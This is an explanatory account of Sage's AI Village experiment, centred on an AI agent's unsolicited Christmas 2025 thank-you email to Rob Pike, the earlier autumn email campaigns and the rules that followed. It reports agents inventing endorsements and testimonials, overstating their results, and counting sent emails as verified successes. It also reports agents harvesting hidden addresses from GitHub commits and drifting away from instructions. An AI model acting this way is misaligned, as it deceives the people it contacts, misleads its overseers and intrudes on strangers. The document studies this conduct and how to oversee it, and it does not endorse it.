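# The AI Village's thank-you email to Rob Pike, December 2025

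## The AI Village and the emails its agents sent before December 2025

On 25 December 2025, an AI agent emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his life's work. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Pike had not asked for the email and had never written to the agent. He responded with an angry public post, and Sage, the non-profit that runs the AI Village, soon told its agents to stop writing to strangers.

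At Bell Labs, Pike belonged to the Unix team and worked on a later operating system, Plan 9. He and Ken Thompson invented UTF-8, the encoding most web pages now use for text. Their paper *Hello World* describes converting all of Plan 9 from ASCII, a character set that covers little beyond English, to a compatible form of Unicode. They believed Plan 9 was the first system to treat all major languages equally throughout its software. At Google, Pike, Thompson and Robert Griesemer created the programming language Go. USENIX, an association of computer systems researchers and engineers, gave Pike its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2026. The December email mentioned most of these accomplishments.

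### Sage's experiment

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a computer and an email account, that acts step by step towards a goal. Sage, an American charity, has run a group of these agents in public since April 2025 under the name AI Village. On its site, AI Digest, Sage describes its mission as building "tools to make sense of the future". In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes Sage as loosely affiliated with the Effective Altruism movement.

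Most tests of AI models use narrow problems under controlled conditions. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Sage's review of the year, Shoshannah Tekofsky argues that such tests don't show what an agent does with a computer, an internet connection and an instruction as loose as "raise money for charity", including whether it makes things up and how it responds when it gets stuck. The AI Village is meant to turn up examples. Tekofsky calls them existence proofs and warns against generalising from them, since Sage runs only one copy of most models and each copy has its own history.

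The project began with four agents working two hours each weekday. By the end of 2025, eleven agents were working four hours a day, and Sage had run 19 models from five companies across 16 goals.

In *How the AI Village works*, a question-and-answer page from the project's second year, co-creator Adam Binksmith explains that everything an agent does goes through one loop. The agent receives a prompt, a block of text describing its situation, and replies by choosing one tool from a menu, such as typing text, clicking at certain coordinates or posting a message to the group chat. Sage's server carries out the choice, takes a screenshot of the agent's screen and sends it back in a new prompt, and the agent chooses again. In 2025 most agents sent email as a person would, by finding the right boxes and buttons in Gmail, so a single email took many turns of the loop.

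The prompt has three parts. Sage's staff write the first, the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions and a reminder of the current goal. The second contains memory notes the agent has written itself. The third covers recent events, including group chat messages from other agents and the agent's latest actions.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so after about every 40 actions Sage's software prompts the agent to write memory notes on whatever it wants to keep. The agent adds these to its earlier notes and starts a fresh session with little else to go on. When the notes grow too long, it rewrites them in shorter form. They carry over from one goal to the next, for months. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the AI Village as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after enough rounds of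 summary, the notes keep a conclusion but lose the doubts that came with it.

Each agent has its own Linux computer, where it can install what it likes, and a Google Workspace account with a working Gmail address. Binksmith told Willison that Sage wants to know how well agents can do real-world tasks such as running a merchandise shop or organising an in-person event, and that they need some way of reaching the outside world to do either. In pursuing their early goals, agents raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to a park in San Francisco for a live story and recruited 39 volunteers for an experiment, all of which depended on reaching the public.

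Sage's staff set each new task, called the Village goal, in a kickoff message to the group chat. Binksmith puts their later interventions at between one and four messages in a typical week. Sage keeps the number low to see what the agents do by themselves. Viewers could also post in the chat for the first few months, and some helped the agents while others played tricks on them. Sage had closed the chat to viewers by the autumn of 2025. Binksmith says it was open to them from April to August, whereas Tekofsky says it closed partway through a shop-running contest that ended in mid-July.

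Staff sometimes stepped in to protect outsiders. In September, during the experiment with volunteers, they stopped the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. But such corrections depend on somebody noticing in time, and Sage learned the scale of the problem with the autumn emails only after the agents had been sending them for a while.

Sage chose the agents' goals, wrote their system prompts and supplied their accounts. Anthropic made the Claude models, as OpenAI and Google made others in the same chat, but had no part in running the project. The agents' email addresses make this less clear because Sage names each agent after its model. The email to Pike came from "Claude Opus 4.5" at the domain agentvillage.org, and Willison saw several comments from people outraged at Anthropic over it. Willison called the naming a bad design choice.

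### The emails of autumn 2025

The December email was far from the first the agents had sent to strangers. In a kickoff message on 20 October 2025, Binksmith set the Village a new goal, "Reduce global poverty as much as you can", and left the method open. The agents built a web page where people could check which government benefits they might qualify for, then looked for users.

AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a day-by-day summary of that goal, reports that the agents first tried to post on Reddit on 28 October, but the site's network security blocked every attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, proposed emailing non-profits instead, and by the end of the day the agents had written to more than 50 organisations. The next day they sent follow-ups marked "TODAY ONLY" and wrote to about 20 more. No staff member had suggested email, and the kickoff message did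 not rule it out.

The second wave followed in November, when the agents' goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. Once it was online, they promoted it by email. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky's account of both campaigns for Sage, mentions games journalists and podcast hosts among the recipients. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* adds schools, technology publications and healthcare companies' staff wellness programmes.

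According to Tekofsky, four Claude agents (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send about 300 emails within two weeks. Most contained false statements. Most also went to addresses the agents had made up, so only a few dozen reached a human.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the AI Village's own timeline. Its day-by-day summaries list 60 to 70 emails for the poverty goal and 120 to 150 for the game, at most 220 in total. They also show a much higher delivery rate. None of the 60 messages to healthcare addresses bounced, and only six of the 29 to technology and games addresses did, which would leave 83 delivered from the game campaign alone.

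Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote those summaries, however, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies. The delivery figures come from the agents' own tallies, and Tekofsky documents at length how these agents habitually overstated their success. Emails that did not bounce may also have gone unread. The agents had guessed many of the healthcare addresses by putting "wellness@" in front of an organisation's domain, and a mail server can accept a message for a mailbox that nobody opens. Sage's "few dozen" is probably closer to the truth, although Tekofsky does not explain how Sage arrived at it.

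### How a refusal became an endorsement

Heifer International, which works against hunger and poverty, was the only charity that answered the agents about the benefits checker. Tekofsky says two of its representatives sent explicit rejections, one to Claude Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich mentions a single reply and thinks it was probably automated.

Opus 4.1 read its rejection correctly. The problems began when Sonnet 4.5 misread the other one, from Heifer. In its chain of thought, the text that a model produces while working out what to do next, Sonnet 4.5 noted that Heifer had declined and then added that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". Heifer had written only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex, which did not show that anyone had read or reviewed the tool.

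Sonnet 4.5 then posted its interpretation to the group chat. It said that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this amounted to "social proof", marketing jargon for evidence that other people already trust a product. The phrase then entered the other agents' prompts and soon their notes. Kozobarich found the supposed validation in memory as something that all future outreach had to include.

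The agents inflated the claim as they sent more emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, though o3, an OpenAI model in the same chat, had done that. One email described Heifer's tester as a Senior Director. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the checker, and invented one or two more charities that were supposedly about to do the same. Sonnet 3.7, until then the most accurate of the agents, wrote that Heifer recommended the tool for addiction recovery programmes. In the most inflated version that Kozobarich quotes, Heifer's teams were checking the eligibility of more than 100 million people and saving 90% of their screening time.

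Opus 4.1 is the odd case because it had received a rejection itself, yet it too ended up describing the checker as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Tekofsky found both the rejection and the "social proof" it had picked up from Sonnet 4.5 in its memory notes, with nothing connecting them. Tekofsky's best guess is doublethink, meaning that the agent held two contradictory beliefs without registering the conflict. The notes fit that guess, but they fit a more ordinary explanation equally well, that the agent was writing a sales email and used whatever in its prompt looked most like a selling point.

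Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the Claude agents' reasoning about these emails, and in November knew of no such case anywhere in the AI Village. Sage then ran a wider search for deliberate deception, and by the end of the year had gone through 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning. Tekofsky reports 64 cases, fewer than one per thousand summaries, in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did. The examples Tekofsky gives are made-up web addresses and actions that the agents never took.

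Sonnet 4.5's misreading cannot be the whole explanation either, since the puzzle game emails also contained false claims without it. Tekofsky observes that most of the agents were accurate at first but became inaccurate after five to ten messages. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that teachers were using it as a warm-up exercise, and Sonnet 3.7 included testimonials from users who did not exist. Sonnet 3.7's reasoning at that point contained only a note to include growth figures "to demonstrate relevance". Sonnet 4.5 made false claims from the start, telling the makers of a games channel that it had followed them "for years".

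It is difficult to say whether the Claude models were worse than the rest. GPT-5 sent seven emails and made the same sort of claims in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and o3 sent none. The Claude agents were starting to go wrong at about seven emails.

The false endorsement also appears in Sage's public timeline. The model-written summary of the poverty goal on AI Digest lists "one polite decline" from Heifer but repeats Sonnet 4.5's original mistaken claim that the charity had at least reviewed the checker.

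### What Sage published in November

Sage made all this public itself in Tekofsky's essay of 21 November 2025, about five weeks before the email to Pike. When Willison quoted the essay on 26 December, it said the Claude agents "sent about 300 emails" and described the made-up addresses as a stroke of luck that "protects us as well". It now says "attempted to send". In place of the remark about luck, it estimates that only a few dozen emails reached anyone and notes that Sage has since told the agents not to email people who haven't asked for it or written first. The newsletter edition, the AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, has the same revisions.

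The new verb is more accurate, and Sage had already disclosed in the old version that most of the addresses were invented, so it was not hiding the failure rate. But the update note covers only the new instruction, so readers today cannot tell that the sentence about the 300 emails was changed.

Both versions of the essay are about honesty. They discuss at length whether the agents were lying to the charities and journalists, but hardly discuss whether the agents should have been emailing them at all. Sage did not change the agents' email accounts, and when it set the December goal, it had still not told the agents to stop emailing strangers.

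## How the email to Rob Pike came to be sent, 22 to 25 December 2025

At 10 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 22 December, Adam Binksmith ended a chess tournament among the agents and gave them a new goal for Christmas week. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's page on that goal, includes the full kickoff message. He asked the agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. For each one they had to "get confirmation that the act of kindness is appreciated for it to count". Since there were ten agents, he recommended trying many directions in parallel and told them not to crowd onto the same idea.

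Binksmith did not mention email or limit whom the agents could approach. The rule about appreciation was the only part of the message that dealt with the recipient's view. It offered little protection, because an agent that thanks a stranger by email learns only afterwards whether the stranger minded. The agents could not make anyone reply, but they could send as many emails as they had time for.

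### Counting sent emails

The agents divided up the work within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would email the maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs in projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tekofsky adds that the agents also answered requests from viewers and gave technical support that week.

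Opus 4.5 sent its first thank-you email that morning to Denis Pushkarev, who maintains core-js, a code library used by many websites. By the end of the day it had sent 11 and Haiku 4.5 had sent 24. On 23 December Haiku sent 31 and Opus 12, while one of the Claude Sonnet agents wrote to 14 craft bloggers. On Christmas Eve Haiku moved on to famous people, including Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript. AI Digest puts the total by then at 118 "verified acts". On Christmas Day Haiku emailed the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton, and the total reached 157.

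"Verified" evidently meant that an agent had proved an email was sent. The agents kept tracking spreadsheets and followed a checklist they called Law M. The checks all took place in the sender's own mailbox. After clicking Send, an agent had to see Gmail's brief "Message sent" notice, then find the new email in the Sent folder. Opus 4.5 also checked that the folder's email count had gone up by one.

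Law M addressed a real weakness. In AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, a guide to the project's data, Sage warns researchers that agents sometimes misreport what happened. AI Digest's profile page *Claude Opus 4.5* describes that model's related habit of typing an email and ending the session without clicking Send, so checking the Sent folder was a sensible precaution. But the agents then treated a passed check as a completed act of kindness, although Binksmith's condition depended on the recipient.

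GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, emailed The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers. A screenshot published by Willison shows GPT-5.2 in a session labelled "Send Carpentries email (Law-M)", opening the header of the sent message to confirm the full address. The subject line ends with "(no reply needed)", and GPT-5.2 repeated this at the bottom of the email. It was probably a courtesy, but under Binksmith's rule a reply was the obvious way for the email to count. Another agent announced that it had finished a first phase by appreciating all nine of its teammates, presumably the other agents, though Binksmith had asked for kindness towards humans.

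AI Digest lists one confirmed positive response by Christmas Day, a warm reply from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada about Blake's chair-caning business. A few other people had replied without explicitly saying thank you. DeepSeek-V3.2 received detailed feedback from one person and a note from Binksmith about a "localhost limitation", which probably means the agent had shared a link that worked only on its own computer.

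There may have been more than one warm reply. According to *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, AI Digest's profile of another agent, that agent spent the week writing three guides for students with children, sent them to 16 organisations and received several confirmations, including one from the president of the National Parents Union. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both accounts, so neither is fully reliable. Even if the profile is right, the number of acts that met Binksmith's condition was very small compared with 157.

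The 157 is hard to interpret because AI Digest gives both running totals, 118 and 157, in passages about Haiku 4.5 without making clear whether they cover that agent or all ten. The emails it lists for the first two days add up to 92. If 118 was the total for everyone, only 26 acts remain for Christmas Eve and for all the agents whose emails it doesn't count. If 118 was Haiku's own total, Haiku must have logged 63 in one day, about twice its earlier pace. AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5* credits that agent with "over a hundred" appreciation emails during the week, which fits either reading. The goal's page describes "hundreds" of emails overall, which fits the second reading somewhat better. Both totals probably come from what the agents claimed in chat, since Sage's software writes these summaries without seeing inside the agents' computer sessions.

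### Six minutes on Christmas Day

Opus 4.5 sent its first email of Christmas Day at 10:14 a.m. Pacific time to Anders Hejlsberg, who designed the programming languages C# and TypeScript at Microsoft. It emailed Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 10:28, and then Pike. Opus reported its progress on Pike's email in four messages to the group chat. Willison later published these messages with their times in UTC, which is eight hours ahead of Pacific time.

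The first is from 18:37:38. Opus had found an address for Pike at golang.org, the domain of the Go project, and typed it into the "To" field. It called Pike "a legendary figure" and listed what the email should cover. The session had ended before Opus could add a subject or any text.

Opus got Pike's email address from GitHub. Programmers can hide their address on their profile, but a commit, meaning a saved change to a project's code, normally includes its author's address. Adding ".patch" to a commit's URL shows the change as plain text, with the author's address near the top. AI Digest reports that Opus discovered this technique on 24 December, and it used a commit in Go's public code to find Pike's address. In the autumn, most of the agents' emails had gone to addresses they had made up. With this method, Opus could reach real people, including those who had chosen not to display an address.

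At 18:39:29 Opus reported that the address was still in place and that it had filled in the subject line as "Thank You for Go, Plan 9, UTF-8, and Decades of Unix Innovation". The session had ended again. Opus noted that the email still had no text and that it had to complete Law M, which it summed up as "58 → 59 in Sent".

By 18:42:26 Opus had typed the whole text using xdotool, a program that imitates a keyboard and mouse. It had not taken a screenshot to check that the text had appeared, and it had not clicked Send. The Sent folder still held 58 emails. This time Opus wrote that it had ended the session itself, a habit its profile describes.

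The last message came at 18:43:34, just under six minutes after the first. Under the heading "Act #3 COMPLETE", Opus wrote that it had clicked Send, the "Message sent" notice had appeared, the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59, and the email was at the top of the folder with the time 10:43 AM. It then listed the day's three recipients and suggested Eich, Torvalds or Ken Thompson as a fourth. Haiku 4.5 had already emailed Eich and Torvalds the day before.

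Opus stopped three times before the email was finished. Each time it wrote out what it had done and what remained, but it didn't consider in any of the four messages whether Pike would want to hear from it. Law M may even be why the email was sent. Opus often left emails unsent, but this time it had a complete draft on its screen and a Sent folder still at 58, and it may have gone back to click the button because of the checklist.

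### The text of the email

The text of the email comes from a screenshot that Pike posted. Opus addressed him as "Dr. Pike" and thanked him "on this Christmas Day" for more than four decades of work. It praised Go for its simplicity, Plan 9 for its ideas about distributed computing, and UTF-8 for letting billions of people communicate in their own languages. It then mentioned his text editors sam and Acme, and two books he wrote with Brian Kernighan, *The Unix Programming Environment* and *The Practice of Programming*. It closed by thanking Pike for showing that good solutions often come from removing complexity.

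Almost all of this is correct. The credits for Go, Plan 9, UTF-8, the two editors and the two books are right. "More than four decades" is also accurate, since Pike wrote the first window system for Unix in 1981. "Dr." is probably wrong. Pike earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Toronto and then went to the California Institute of Technology, but the usual biographical summaries list no doctorate. The subject line is also slightly imprecise because it puts everything under Unix, although Pike and colleagues built Plan 9 as a separate system.

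This email did not have the main fault of the autumn ones, which were full of invented endorsements, but it was no more personal. Opus had never dealt with Pike, and nearly everything it wrote could have come from an encyclopaedia entry.

The email made clear that an AI had sent it. The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", and Opus signed with its model name and the AI Village's web address. The email also included a notice below the signature that the sender was an AI system, that its conversations appear publicly online by default, and that Pike should not share anything private.

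Sage's mail system probably added that notice, along with part of the subject line. In Pike's screenshot the subject starts with "From AI, Public:", but Opus left those words out both times it quoted the subject in chat. GPT-5.2's email to The Carpentries, as it appears in the agent's own mailbox, has neither the prefix nor the notice. The simplest explanation is that Sage had set up its Google accounts to add both to outgoing mail. If so, someone at Sage had considered what to tell strangers who received email from the agents, but apparently hadn't considered whether the agents should email strangers at all.

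### Who decided what

Sage's staff chose the goal, kept it in Opus's system prompt, and set the rule for counting acts. They also gave Opus its accounts, including, according to Binksmith, one on GitHub. At the time, they did not require a person to approve an email before it went out.

Opus 4.5 chose to thank programmers, picked Pike, looked up his email address, wrote the text and clicked Send. Nothing in the kickoff message pointed to Pike or to programming. Several of Opus's teammates had taken part in the autumn emails, but Opus joined the AI Village after them, on 25 November, so it wasn't repeating a campaign of its own.

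The email depended on both Sage's setup and Opus's choices. If Sage had given the same goal to agents without email accounts, they could not have emailed Pike. Opus could also have spent the week on people who had asked for help, as some of the other agents did for part of the week.

### How Willison recovered the log

The AI Village's website lets visitors replay what the agents did on a given day, but Willison could not easily find the Pike email that way. In his browser's developer tools, he saw that the replay page was downloading what looked like full transcripts as JSON, a common text format for data. He used shot-scraper, a command-line tool, to open the page in an automated browser, wait ten seconds and save all the page's downloads in one file.

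A search of that file turned up Pike's name. Willison then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, copy the exact text of the relevant entries and write a script to make them readable. This meant using one Claude model to investigate another, but his instructions left it little room to reword anything, and he published the method so that others could repeat it. Pike's screenshot of the email he received also supports the result, showing the same subject line (apart from the prefix), the same topics and the same time to the minute.

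Opus recorded the email at 10:43 AM, but Pike's screenshot shows 5:43 AM. Opus's time is Pacific, which makes it 18:43 UTC and agrees with the log. Pike's is probably Sydney time, which is eleven hours ahead of UTC in December, because he lives partly in Australia. If so, the Christmas greeting reached him early on the morning of 26 December. Gmail also labelled the email "4 hours ago" in the screenshot, so Pike took it at around 22:43 UTC, when it was still the afternoon of Christmas Day in California.

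The day numbers also differ. Willison's link leads to the replay of Day 265, whereas Opus headed its list of recipients "Day 268". Opus had the right number for Christmas Day. AI Digest counts from 2 April 2025 as Day 1, and its timeline gives 20 October as Day 202, which works only if weekends count. On that basis 22 December is Day 265 and Christmas Day is Day 268. This contradicts AI Digest's description of the count as "skipping most weekends", which would put Christmas well short of 268. Willison's link goes to the first day of the kindness goal, and the page evidently loaded the later days as well.

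One date in AI Digest's summary cannot be right. The summary says Opus found a complaint from van Rossum at 18:10 UTC on 25 December, 18 minutes before Opus recorded sending him the email. It then quotes an agent saying that the complaints justified "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith announced at 18:00 on 26 December. Most likely, the time is correct and the date is a day early.

Sage has since released much fuller data. On 16 June 2026 Binksmith announced in the AI Village newsletter that researchers could apply for it on HuggingFace, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. It covers about 1.14 million computer actions, with the agents' messages and screenshots, and would let researchers see what was on Opus's screen when it clicked Send. Sage reviews every request by hand, and only people it approves can read the original transcripts there. Even they do not get the exact prompts that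 the agents received, which Sage is withholding and may release separately.

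## Pike's response and the new rules for the agents

Pike posted a screenshot of the email on the social network Bluesky, with a few lines that began "Fuck you people" and ended "I can't remember the last time I was this angry". He posted it no earlier than about 22:43 UTC on 25 December, when he took the screenshot. Slashdot's *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment* reports that the post received 6,900 likes and 1,800 reposts.

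Pike lets only logged-in Bluesky users see his posts, so many people read this one in transcription, which is also the source of the quotations here. Willison's transcription matches the one in Abhishek Prakash's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* (2025), except that Prakash put asterisks in some of the swear words. Only parts of Pike's follow-up are available. Slashdot quotes a complaint about training data. Two commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, quote an apology, but they disagree slightly about how the apology began, according to a copy of their thread on the site frontpage. One of them also linked to a milder post about the email on Pike's Mastodon account.

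### What Pike objected to

Most of Pike's anger was about the AI industry. He accused it of "raping the planet" and "spending trillions on toxic, unrecyclable equipment". He also accused it of "blowing up society" but did not explain how.

Pike then complained that, after all that, the industry had taken the time to "have your vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software". He seems to have minded being thanked for simplicity as much as being thanked by a machine. Opus's email praised him for showing that good solutions remove complexity, but sending its few paragraphs had taken a large language model several computer sessions.

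In the follow-up, Pike added that the industry had trained "your monster" on data "produced in part by my own hands", with neither credit nor payment. He didn't name the data. Go's source code and many of his writings are public, so AI companies have probably used some of his work, but neither he nor the people who transcribed his words showed which.

Pike's "you people" can hardly have meant Sage alone. He wrote of trillions in spending, while Binksmith puts the AI Village's computing and infrastructure costs at about $10,000 a month in 2026. Pike also did not complain that the email was unsolicited or that nobody had checked it before it went out. Nearly everything in his post would still have applied if a Sage employee had read and approved the email. Sage's new rules were about unsolicited contact, so they addressed only a small part of what he was angry about.

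Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, reacted similarly to a thank-you email signed by Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Thanks AI!*, posted as richhickey, he described it as flattery written "to express an emotion unfelt, with no intention whatsoever". He then wrote a sarcastic letter of thanks, also addressed to the people selling AI rather than to Sage.

### Google and Mark V. Shaney

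Many of the replies to Pike focused on Pike himself. On Hacker News, critics pointed out that he had worked at Google for nearly two decades. They argued that Google makes its money from advertising and tracking, and that it ran power-hungry data centres long before generative AI. They added that Pike could have worked anywhere but had stayed, and that he was still using Gmail in the screenshot. One critic thought Google was still paying his salary, but others replied that he had left.

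Pike's defenders also argued that the scale had changed. One claimed that data centres' electricity use had been roughly flat for a decade until about 2022. Someone else checked the chart behind the claim and found that use had more than doubled between 2014 and 2022. So Pike's old employer was part of a growing problem while he worked there, even if AI has since made it grow much faster.

Another defender called the charge a "purity test" that nobody could pass. The most careful critic conceded that a person's career can't refute their argument, but thought it a reasonable guide to how much weight to give the argument when there are hundreds to consider. That seems fair. Google's record may make Pike a less persuasive critic of data centres, but it has no bearing on whether AI companies used his work without credit, or on whether he should be pleased when a machine thanks him.

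Pike had already conceded part of the charge in his follow-up, where he apologised for his "inadvertent, naive if minor role in enabling this assault". Some critics thought one line was too little after so many years. Another had found a 2012 interview in which Pike said he wanted "no disks, no state, my world entirely in the network", and thought Pike had helped bring about the data centres he now deplored.

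A long exchange began with the commenter suralind, who could not understand the hostility towards Pike. Suralind compared the email to a pay rise of about 50 cents a month that some workers at a Polish company once got, which felt insulting. In the same exchange, the commenter deaux objected to people who raise environmental concerns only when AI comes up and continue to eat beef. But deaux knew nothing about how Pike lived and offered to apologise if he turned out to be a vegetarian who rarely flew.

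The most awkward reply for Pike came from a commenter on Slashdot's story, who brought up Mark V. Shaney, an account that posted computer-generated text to net.singles, a group on the early discussion network Usenet, in the 1980s. Pike designed the system and Bruce Ellis programmed it. Don P. Mitchell wrote the part that generated text and first showed it to them using the *Tao Te Ching*. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) raised the account again in July, while sympathising with Pike's reaction.

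The name is a pun on "Markov chain", a process in which each step depends only on the most recent ones. According to the Wikipedia description quoted on Language Log, the program listed every run of three consecutive words in a sample of text. It started with two words, found all the runs that began with them, chose one at random and added its third word. Then it did the same with the last two words. If the members of net.singles had written "looking for love" twice and "looking for work" once, the program would follow "looking for" with "love" two times out of three. According to Language Log, this description is probably not quite right, since language models of the period estimated word probabilities with better methods than simple counting.

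Many readers took Mark V. Shaney for a real person, whereas Opus told Pike that it was an AI. But people could scroll past a post in a public group more easily than Pike could ignore an email addressed to him by name. The comparison most weakens Pike's point about training data, which the Slashdot reader didn't mention. Although the difference in scale is enormous, the program also made its posts out of other people's posts, and nothing in the description suggests that anyone asked them or gave them credit. Pike may or may not have had Mark V. Shaney in mind when he apologised for his "minor role".

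### Whether the complaints or the ban came first

At least two other recipients complained to the agents directly. Dan Abramov, a programmer known for his work on React, a library for building web pages, told Opus to let "the entire village" know that spamming people was not a kindness, and to confirm that it had done so. According to AI Digest, Guido van Rossum replied only "Stop."

According to AI Digest's model-written summary, Opus found both complaints at 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day, before it had written to van Rossum. That date is probably a day early. If so, Opus read the complaints ten minutes after Binksmith banned unsolicited email, and an agent then welcomed them as support for "Adam's new policy".

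Opus probably found both complaints, Abramov's and van Rossum's, on the 26th. Its messages about the Pike email mention no complaint, though it wrote them about half an hour after it supposedly read Abramov's, and the agent who welcomed the new policy mentioned Abramov and van Rossum together. Still, only half of the entry may be wrong, and Opus may have read Abramov's complaint on Christmas Day. That would reflect worse on the agents, because they went on thanking strangers for the rest of the day. The transcripts that Sage now shares with approved researchers should show when Opus read it.

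The agents therefore probably stopped because Binksmith told them to. AI Digest's introduction to the goal gives a different impression. Sage has changed its wording at least twice. Slashdot quotes a version in which the agents build an opt-in platform "that nobody asked for", and Prakash quotes one in which they build "thoughtful consent-based frameworks". In both of these versions and the current one, the agents receive complaints and then change course. None of the three includes Binksmith's order, which appears only further down the page.

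Pike's post contributed more to the ban than the complaints sent to Opus did. The agents work from 18:00 to 22:00 UTC in winter, so they had finished for the day when he posted. Binksmith announced the ban at the start of their next run. By then the Hacker News thread was at least about 11 hours old, judging by a commenter who noted that the AI Village's countdown to its next task had 11 hours left.

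Another commenter in the thread wrote that Opus was "at this moment" preparing to email William Kahan, a 92-year-old winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Slashdot also mentions an email to Kahan. The commenter was probably watching a replay of Christmas Day, since the agents were not running overnight. The timing matters because emailing Kahan after Pike's post would look bad for Sage.

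In a reply to Willison's article, Binksmith attributed the decision to Pike's "strong negative experience" and a reception from other people that was "more negative than we would have predicted". He would have mentioned Pike in any case, because the article was about him. The other people could include Abramov and van Rossum, if Sage's staff had looked through the agents' mail, or could just be commenters on Hacker News. The timing best fits a public row that led to the ban, with the agents discovering the private complaints just afterwards.

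Complaining to an agent did not reliably stop it. Binksmith admits on his 2026 question-and-answer page that the agents often don't read or act on incoming email because they are too busy with their goal.

### Two bans in 37 minutes

Binksmith barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. He added the new rule to their prompt and also sent it to them as a message. The prompt matters more, because a chat message soon drops out of the agents' view.

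The agents dropped their email campaigns and turned to open-source software. Some began preparing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that its maintainers have to read before accepting or rejecting. Although a good pull request is more useful to maintainers than a thank-you note, a bad one takes up more of their time. At 18:37, 37 minutes after the first ban, Binksmith told the agents not to open pull requests or post comments on GitHub either.

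His first instruction had been about email, and the agents preparing pull requests treated it as applying only to email, although the group had already begun writing about consent. The second ban also ended work that had been planned from the beginning, since Gemini 3 Pro had been assigned to fix bugs on GitHub on the Monday.

With both routes closed, several agents worked together on a manual, which AI Digest calls "Pull-Based, Consent-Centric Kindness: A Field Guide for AI Village". "Pull-based" means a person asks for help before an agent offers any. GPT-5.1 summed up the idea as "Kindness without the option to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile." The guide had appendices on technical operations and a decision tree for judging whether a kindness project was acceptable.

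It is a good sentence, and AI Digest's summary calls the work "actually impressive", but it is weak evidence that the agents had learned anything. They took up the subject of consent only after staff told them what they had done wrong, and language models are good at elaborating on whatever they have just read.

At 20:17 UTC Atlas Goldberg, a follower of the project who had contacted Opus about an interview, suggested a website where people could ask the agents for help. Within hours the agents had a working form, with consent boxes and a limit on the number of requests. They asked Binksmith for approval at 20:59 and spent the rest of the run checking Gmail for an answer. None came, so they wrote handover notes for Day 270.

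Day 270 was a Saturday, when the agents don't work, and the goal had ended the day before. Still, the agents had asked a person before opening the form to the public, which none of them had done before they emailed hundreds of strangers.

In his reply to Willison, Binksmith wrote that Sage had not "really grappled with" the behaviour before then because the agents had not been emailing many people "until recently". He thought Sage should probably have changed the prompt in late October, when the agents began emailing organisations for the poverty goal. Sage had known about the habit since at least its own essay in November.

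He conceded little about the harm, expecting the time wasted to be "pretty minimal", and he defended the experiment. Tom Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, quotes him as calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

### Telling the agents and stopping them

Willison first thought that telling the agents not to email people was a poor solution, since Sage could take away their Google accounts instead. He changed his mind because the agents can freely use a computer with a web browser, so an agent without an account could register for a free one elsewhere. Sage would therefore need the instruction even if it removed the accounts. A commenter in suralind's thread went further and argued that removing the accounts would work less well than an instruction.

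Willison is right that removing the accounts would not be enough, but the commenter's stronger claim doesn't follow. Sage could have done both. Opus sent the email to Pike from the account Sage had given it, and setting up a new one would have been an extra obstacle for agents that often failed to press Send. However, losing the accounts would have had a real drawback, because the agents also use them to sign in to other websites and to answer people who write to them.

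A Slashdot reader suggested a compromise in which the agents' emails would be held until a person had checked them. Sage could have done this without taking away any accounts. A determined agent could still have avoided the check by opening a new account, but the log contains no sign that Opus would have tried. Opus used its existing mailbox because that was the obvious way to send an email.

In Sage's review of 2025, published in February 2026, Tekofsky reports that the agents developed habits that overrode explicit instructions over time. OpenAI's models, for instance, left their assigned tasks to work on spreadsheets. An agent that went back to outreach in the same way would waste other people's time.

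Tekofsky lists the thank-you emails among several cases where oversight "proved necessary", along with the autumn emails, a chess tournament in which agents used a chess program to win, and the experiment that nearly misled its volunteers. She accepts that Sage could have foreseen all of these failures, but says it is hard to predict how severe they will be. She describes Sage's remedy, which was still an instruction, as prompting the agents not to send unsolicited "messages" to humans. This is broader than Binksmith's first instruction because it covers more than email.

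### Approval before first contact

By June 2026 Sage had replaced the outright ban with an approval system, which Binksmith describes on his question-and-answer page. Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the text through a tool called "request outreach approval". Sage's staff then approve or deny the request.

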